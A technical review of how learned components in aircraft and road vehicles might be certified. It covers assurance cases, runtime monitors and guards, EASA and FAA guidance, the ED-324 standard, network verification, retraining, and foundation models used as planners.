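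Dependence between two assumptions can make a large difference when only one of them has to hold. Suppose a car has two distance sensors, with confidences of 95 and 90 per cent, and the safety proof needs only one to be accurate. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent. If fog causes all the first sensor's errors and always makes the second wrong too, the chance is 5 per cent, ten times as high. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore call for combining confidences according to how the assumptions depend on each other.

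If the proof is sound and the individual confidences are accurate, the combined confidence is a lower limit on the probability that the car is safe. The true probability can be higher because, for instance, poor grip does no harm when the road ahead is clear. A combined confidence of 85 per cent therefore does not imply a 15 per cent chance of a crash.

The 2021 paper presented a plan but no experimental results. The team later tested the method in two case studies. The combined monitors gave more accurate probabilities than the individual ones and successfully predicted safety violations. But some of these confidences come from neural networks and may become inaccurate in unfamiliar conditions. They are also far too coarse to support a claim of one failure per billion hours. A sensible use is to make the vehicle slow down or start its fallback when confidence falls, which Ruchkin and colleagues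 left to future work.

### Arguing from the conclusion

People who write an assurance case know which conclusion they want, so they may collect evidence for it and overlook evidence against it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases on these grounds. A well-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

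Engineers working on monitored systems could make the same mistake. Jäger and colleagues increased the prediction time on their delivery robot until it stopped breaking its limit. They were open about this, but someone writing an assurance case could present the final value as a margin derived from analysis.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that ordinary certification also depends on an argument, but nobody has fully written it down. Rowanhill and colleagues describe the rationale behind the handbook's criteria as "informal or unrecorded". Reviewers can challenge a written argument more easily. For example, a reader can catch the swapped assumptions in the underwater vehicle's formula by comparing the formula with the explanation beside it.

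This reply is convincing only if someone looks for errors and has the power to stop deployment. Using independent reviewers and fixing the acceptance criteria before testing both help, but neither guarantees that the reviewers will think of the right objection.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest having the monitor check the safety case's claims directly, to protect against flaws in the case. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate system monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft ignored its low-fuel warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed. A safety case for the fuel system would probably have included a claim about how fuel should be distributed among the tanks. A monitor that checked this claim could have warned the crew much earlier in the flight.

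## What can be certified today, and what cannot?

A regulator must accept a system's assurance case before the system can enter service. As of late 2026, aviation regulators will consider a learned component if it stopped learning before installation and its failure would do limited harm. They have no agreed way to approve one whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

Aviation grades software by the worst effect its failure could have. Level A covers failures that could destroy the aircraft, and level B those that could kill or seriously injure some of the people on board. Level C covers failures that significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, and level D covers minor ones.

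### Aviation rules in Europe and the United States

EASA also classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. Issue 2 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. A system like TaxiNet would probably be Level 2 with a pilot supervising it and Level 3 without one.

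Criticality also limits what can be certified. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that EASA will initially accept learned components only at levels C and D, and only if developers train them on labelled examples before deployment. EASA also refuses to lower a component's level merely because it is part of a larger system. This is a problem for designers who hope a verified guard will reduce the evidence they need about the network.

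EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025, it proposed general requirements for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to add these requirements to the regulations for each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was still moving towards such requirements in September.

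The proposal does not allow certified systems to learn in operation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that models must learn offline and that developers must introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. This rule excludes CogRun and other controllers that improve as they operate, but it should not exclude He and Schumann's monitor, which switches between fixed networks.

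EASA published a draft of Issue 3 in June 2026, which it says extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning. A controller can learn by trial and error in a simulator and remain fixed afterwards, so covering reinforcement learning does not mean permitting learning in flight.

EASA expects monitoring, and in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators it suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment (EASA, 2026). A manufacturer might do much of this by reviewing flight records every month, whereas a runtime monitor has to act within seconds. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe runtime monitors as one of several methods that EASA is still exploring for meeting its objectives.

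The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual projects, agreeing with each applicant on the evidence they will provide. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and limits initial approvals to the first kind. It favours starting with low-criticality functions and with lower-risk operations such as drones and cargo flights.

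The FAA has also said that applicants should state how closely a trained model's outputs match the expected ones, how large its errors are likely to be, how confident they are in that estimate and how much a small change in the input alters the output. They should also show that their data cover all valid inputs, and describe the model's behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no FAA requirement for a runtime monitor. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such functions with confidence.

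### The shared standard

Both regulators are helping to write a standard that applicants could use in Europe or the United States. EUROCAE, a European standards body, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE calls it ARP6983. It covers levels C and D and models trained offline on labelled examples.

ED-324 extends the V-shaped process that engineers use for ordinary systems. They work down the V by breaking requirements into a detailed design, then back up it by testing the result against each layer of requirements. The standard joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, engineers specify, train and test the model. In the second, they turn it into flight software and check that it still behaves as it did in training.

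The draft standard went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development. According to EUROCAE, a study of what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning has a target date of June 2027.

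Publishing the standard may not settle the differences between the regulators. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants evidence about the deployed model, so it is concerned about the draft's emphasis on the development process. EASA's main concern is whether the standard will be ready in time for its own rules.

### How close a learned function has come to approval

The documented case closest to certification is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose the function because it is at level D and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

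Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process. The two then agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved document. The agreement does not approve a product that contains the network. This account comes partly from Collins, where Cofer works.

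Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to formally approve the first AI applications by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper names no such approvals and describes applications such as assistance to aircrew as "being explored".

### Rules for cars

Car regulators mostly judge the behaviour of the whole vehicle. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what an assurance case for an autonomous vehicle should address. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles. Under both, manufacturers should keep monitoring their systems after release. Neither document has an equivalent of aviation's criticality limit for neural networks.

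The UN rules approved in June 2026 require a vehicle to reach a mitigated risk condition when it cannot continue, but they do not provide for certifying its neural networks separately. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Waymo's cars therefore carry passengers while relying on learned perception, although no aviation regulator has an agreed way to approve a network whose errors could be similarly deadly.

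### When a conventional guard is enough

Christensen and colleagues show how a simple guard could make even a poor network certifiable. The guard, called a safety net, stores the correct answer for each entry in their collision-avoidance table that the network gets wrong. The software rounds the current situation to the nearest one in the table, then uses the safety net's answer if there is one and the network's answer otherwise.

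One of their systems advises pilots to turn and the other to climb or descend.

| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations listed | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks and safety net | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The reason for using a network is to save memory. Even a heavily reduced version of the full collision-avoidance table would need at least 4 GiB, whereas a recent flight-management computer has 512 MB. A less accurate network needs a larger safety net, but the combined system still gives the table's answer every time.

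The developers have checked every listed input, so there are no new ones. This also avoids a difficulty in EASA's guidance, which asks developers for a numerical limit on how much worse a model may do on new inputs. For large networks, statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful.

However, Christensen and colleagues have shown only that the answer is correct for the other aircraft's rounded position, not for its real one. The turning system lists 41 directions for the other aircraft. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change the aircraft's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that shifts its position by almost 800 feet.

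The study also used simplified systems. The turning system assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, about five times as fast. Each network covers 53,792 situations, while Christensen and colleagues estimate that each comparable part of the full system would cover about 1.2 billion.

A safety net is impossible for a neural network that takes camera images, because no table could list every image. Even at TaxiNet's reduced size of 8 by 16 pixels, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images if each pixel can take 256 shades of grey.

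Some functions without such a table can still have a conventional guard. The braking car has one because a separate sensor can measure the danger and a fallback can remove that danger. A function has no adequate guard if nothing else on board can check its output. For example, a lidar detector can find an obstacle but cannot read a "No Entry" sign.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight, which helicopters have no sensor to measure. A simple check could reject an estimate below the empty weight or above the permitted maximum, but it would miss an estimate within that range that was 800 kilograms too low.

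### Stating what a network should do

Developers who have no table or independent measurement need another way to define a correct output. Valot and colleagues could not write a formula for the weight, so they set statistical requirements. The average error on test flights must be below 3 per cent of the maximum take-off weight, and the estimates must account for more than 80 per cent of the variation in weight. The averages in operation must also have a 99 per cent probability of lying within 5 per cent of those in the test.

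Averages can conceal dangerous errors. For a helicopter with a maximum weight of 10 tonnes, the average error must be below 300 kilograms. Suppose the network is wrong by 250 kilograms on 99 per cent of flights and by 3 tonnes on the rest. The average is then

0.99 × 250 + 0.01 × 3,000 = 277.5 kg,

which meets the requirement. A warning system that relied on this estimate could be badly misled once in every hundred take-offs, so it would also need a limit on how often large errors occur.

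The network uses 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, taken 25 times over about 12 seconds. Written rules mark its output as invalid when the measurements fall outside the operational design domain. Engineers can write such rules for speed and altitude because each has a meaningful range. Ranges for individual pixels would be almost useless for checking whether a camera network was seeing a familiar scene.

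Zheng and colleagues propose describing a perception network with a contract that states the conditions the network needs, such as a certain image quality, and what its output must include. A pedestrian detector would have to give the pedestrian's position, how long that information remains valid and how uncertain it is. It would also have to report "unknown" when its conditions were not met, so that the car could slow down instead of treating an unreliable output as correct.

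A contract clarifies the requirement, but developers still have to show that the network fulfils it. They also need a way to detect when the contract's conditions no longer hold, which again raises the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

### Verifying a network in a closed loop

A mathematical proof could cover inputs that nobody has tested. Christensen and colleagues trace such proofs to Reluplex, a program that proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks. A typical property is that, within a certain range of positions, the network never advises a turn towards a nearby aircraft.

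Neural networks are hard to verify because they can behave in so many ways. Each of Christensen and colleagues' turning networks has three layers of 100 units and about 21,000 adjustable numbers. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs can rule out most of these combinations in groups, but the time they need can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

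Approximate methods are faster than exact ones but leave some questions undecided. An earlier safety-net study therefore ran a fast approximate program first, then used slower exact ones on the regions it had not settled. The researchers kept the problem manageable by fixing the speeds of both aircraft and considering only the moment of closest approach, which left 304,000 regions to check. A later comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance found none that could both settle every question and handle large networks.

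These proofs concern single answers. In a closed loop, each answer moves the aircraft, which changes the next input. A proof about the whole loop has to follow every possible position through many steps, and its approximations build up. If the input comes from a camera, the proof also needs a model of the image the camera would record from each position.

Zheng and colleagues point to a more practical approach, which replaces the network in the proof with a statistical limit on its error. The limit can vary with the situation, for example allowing larger errors at greater distances. Engineers then verify the rest of the loop for any error within the limit. The guarantee is only as strong as the limit. If errors exceed it on one step in 1,000, the chance of this happening at least once in 100 steps could be as high as 10 per cent.

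This method does not depend on the size of the network, which matters because some robot-control models have billions of parameters. But it requires test data that represent real operation, so it does not remove the need for statistical evidence about the network.

### Showing that a monitor is dependable

Engineers can now prove that a conventional monitor's software matches its specification. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) does this for Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer writes a short description of the conditions to watch for, and Copilot translates it into a C program.

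The CopilotVerifier tool compares the description with the C program and proves that, for any sequence of inputs, both raise the same alarms at the same steps with the same data. It also proves that the program cannot crash or, in another mode, that it crashes only when the description would.

The tool found several faults in Copilot. One involved a function that returns the sign of a number. For an input of zero, the description gave 0 and the C program gave 1. A monitor could have worked correctly in almost every test and failed when a measurement was exactly zero. The team completed the project in just under a year, so this kind of proof is practical.

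The proof cannot show that the engineer chose the right condition to watch for, which Scott and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

A learned monitor is harder to certify because there is no short description to compare the program with. The helicopter system, for example, has written rules but also a learned detector for unfamiliar inputs, trained on unlabeled data. Valot and colleagues note that the draft standard, ED-324, does not cover this type of learning. It therefore covers the network that estimates the weight but not the learned monitor that checks the network's inputs.

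Training a monitor on labelled data would bring it within the standard's scope, but the criticality limit would still apply. If the monitor guards against the loss of the aircraft, ASTM F3269 implies that it must meet level A, and EASA does not yet accept learned components at that level.

### Keeping an approval after retraining

A retrained network is a changed product, so its developers need to show which evidence remains valid. EASA requires a similar analysis if the developers change the hardware or software that runs the network, because the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

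The helicopter team reduced this work by separating the network's code from its parameters. DO-178C already lets developers manage certain data separately from code. Retraining changes only the parameters, so the evidence about the code remains valid. The developers must still repeat the accuracy and robustness tests, and they would have to revise the code if they added layers to the network.

They also need to show that the network behaves on the aircraft as it did on the training computer. Its behavior can differ because computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer adds 10²⁰, −10²⁰ and 1 in that order, it gets 1. If it adds the last two first, it usually gets 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. A neural network adds thousands of numbers, and two computers may add them in different orders.

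*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) uses an error budget to limit how far the installed network may differ from the trained one. The installed network's largest error cannot exceed the trained network's largest error plus the largest difference between their outputs. If the requirement allows an error of 3 units and the trained network's largest error in testing is 2.6, the installed version may differ by up to 0.4. The helicopter study was stricter and required both versions to give identical outputs, so that test results for one also apply to the other.

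These methods preserve evidence about the program and its installation, but not about a competence monitor, which developers must retest with the retrained network.

### Foundation models as planners

Foundation models are large, general-purpose networks, such as language models, that developers adapt to many tasks, including robot planning. They are too large for existing proof methods, and their possible inputs and outputs are too varied to list.

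In their October 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues argue that such models should assist a system without directly controlling it. The model would help turn camera images into an explicit description of the objects in the scene, their positions and the relations between them. It could also suggest plans or safety rules. Conventional software would check as much as possible against formal requirements, with a Simplex layer beneath.

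If a model suggests that a car pass a parked lorry on the left, a checker can test whether the lane is wide enough, whether an oncoming vehicle is too close and whether the road markings permit the manoeuvre. The checker does not need to know how the model arrived at the suggestion.

The checker depends on the description of the scene, though. If the model leaves out a cyclist beside the lorry, the plan may pass every test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that errors in perception carry over into the description and say engineers should not treat it as the truth. An independent sensor that could detect the cyclist would protect better than another check of the same description.

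The agenda organises existing methods and sets out research problems, but it does not demonstrate a complete system. Its open problems include how to combine test results with proofs and how to certify a system whose model, data and specifications all change. It also excludes an increasingly common design, in which a vision-language-action model such as π0 sends movement commands directly to a robot.

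### Should regulators certify only the guard?

Some researchers would focus certification on the guard, as ASTM F3269 allows. Testing a complex network to the level that aviation requires is impractical, whereas a proof about the guard still holds after the network is retrained. Christensen and colleagues take this position furthest, since the accuracy of their networks affects only how much memory the system needs.

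Regulators have so far asked for evidence about the network as well. EASA expects a learned component to meet every requirement of its assigned level, and the FAA did not reduce its requirements for Collins's network even though the network was one part of a larger system. Neither position settles what regulators would require if a strong automatic guard were in place, because a human pilot checked Collins's network.

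This evidence is useful because a guard protects only against hazards that its designers foresaw and its sensors can measure. A network that performs badly will also trigger the fallback often, and each use carries some risk. EASA adds that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, a danger no automatic guard removes. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's article that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or trace their decisions, partly because investigators must be able to examine failures.

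A guard can greatly reduce the evidence required about the network. Suppose the aircraft is allowed at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses. The network can then be allowed to trigger the fallback at most once every 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 hours in which the fallback is never triggered. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would fly those hours in one year, compared with 10,000 years for the test required without a guard.

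Developers would have to repeat at least part of that test after retraining. The calculation also assumes that the guard catches every dangerous command. No such guard exists for road signs or helicopter weight, so regulators have to rely on evidence about the network itself. They currently accept that evidence only for functions at levels C and D.
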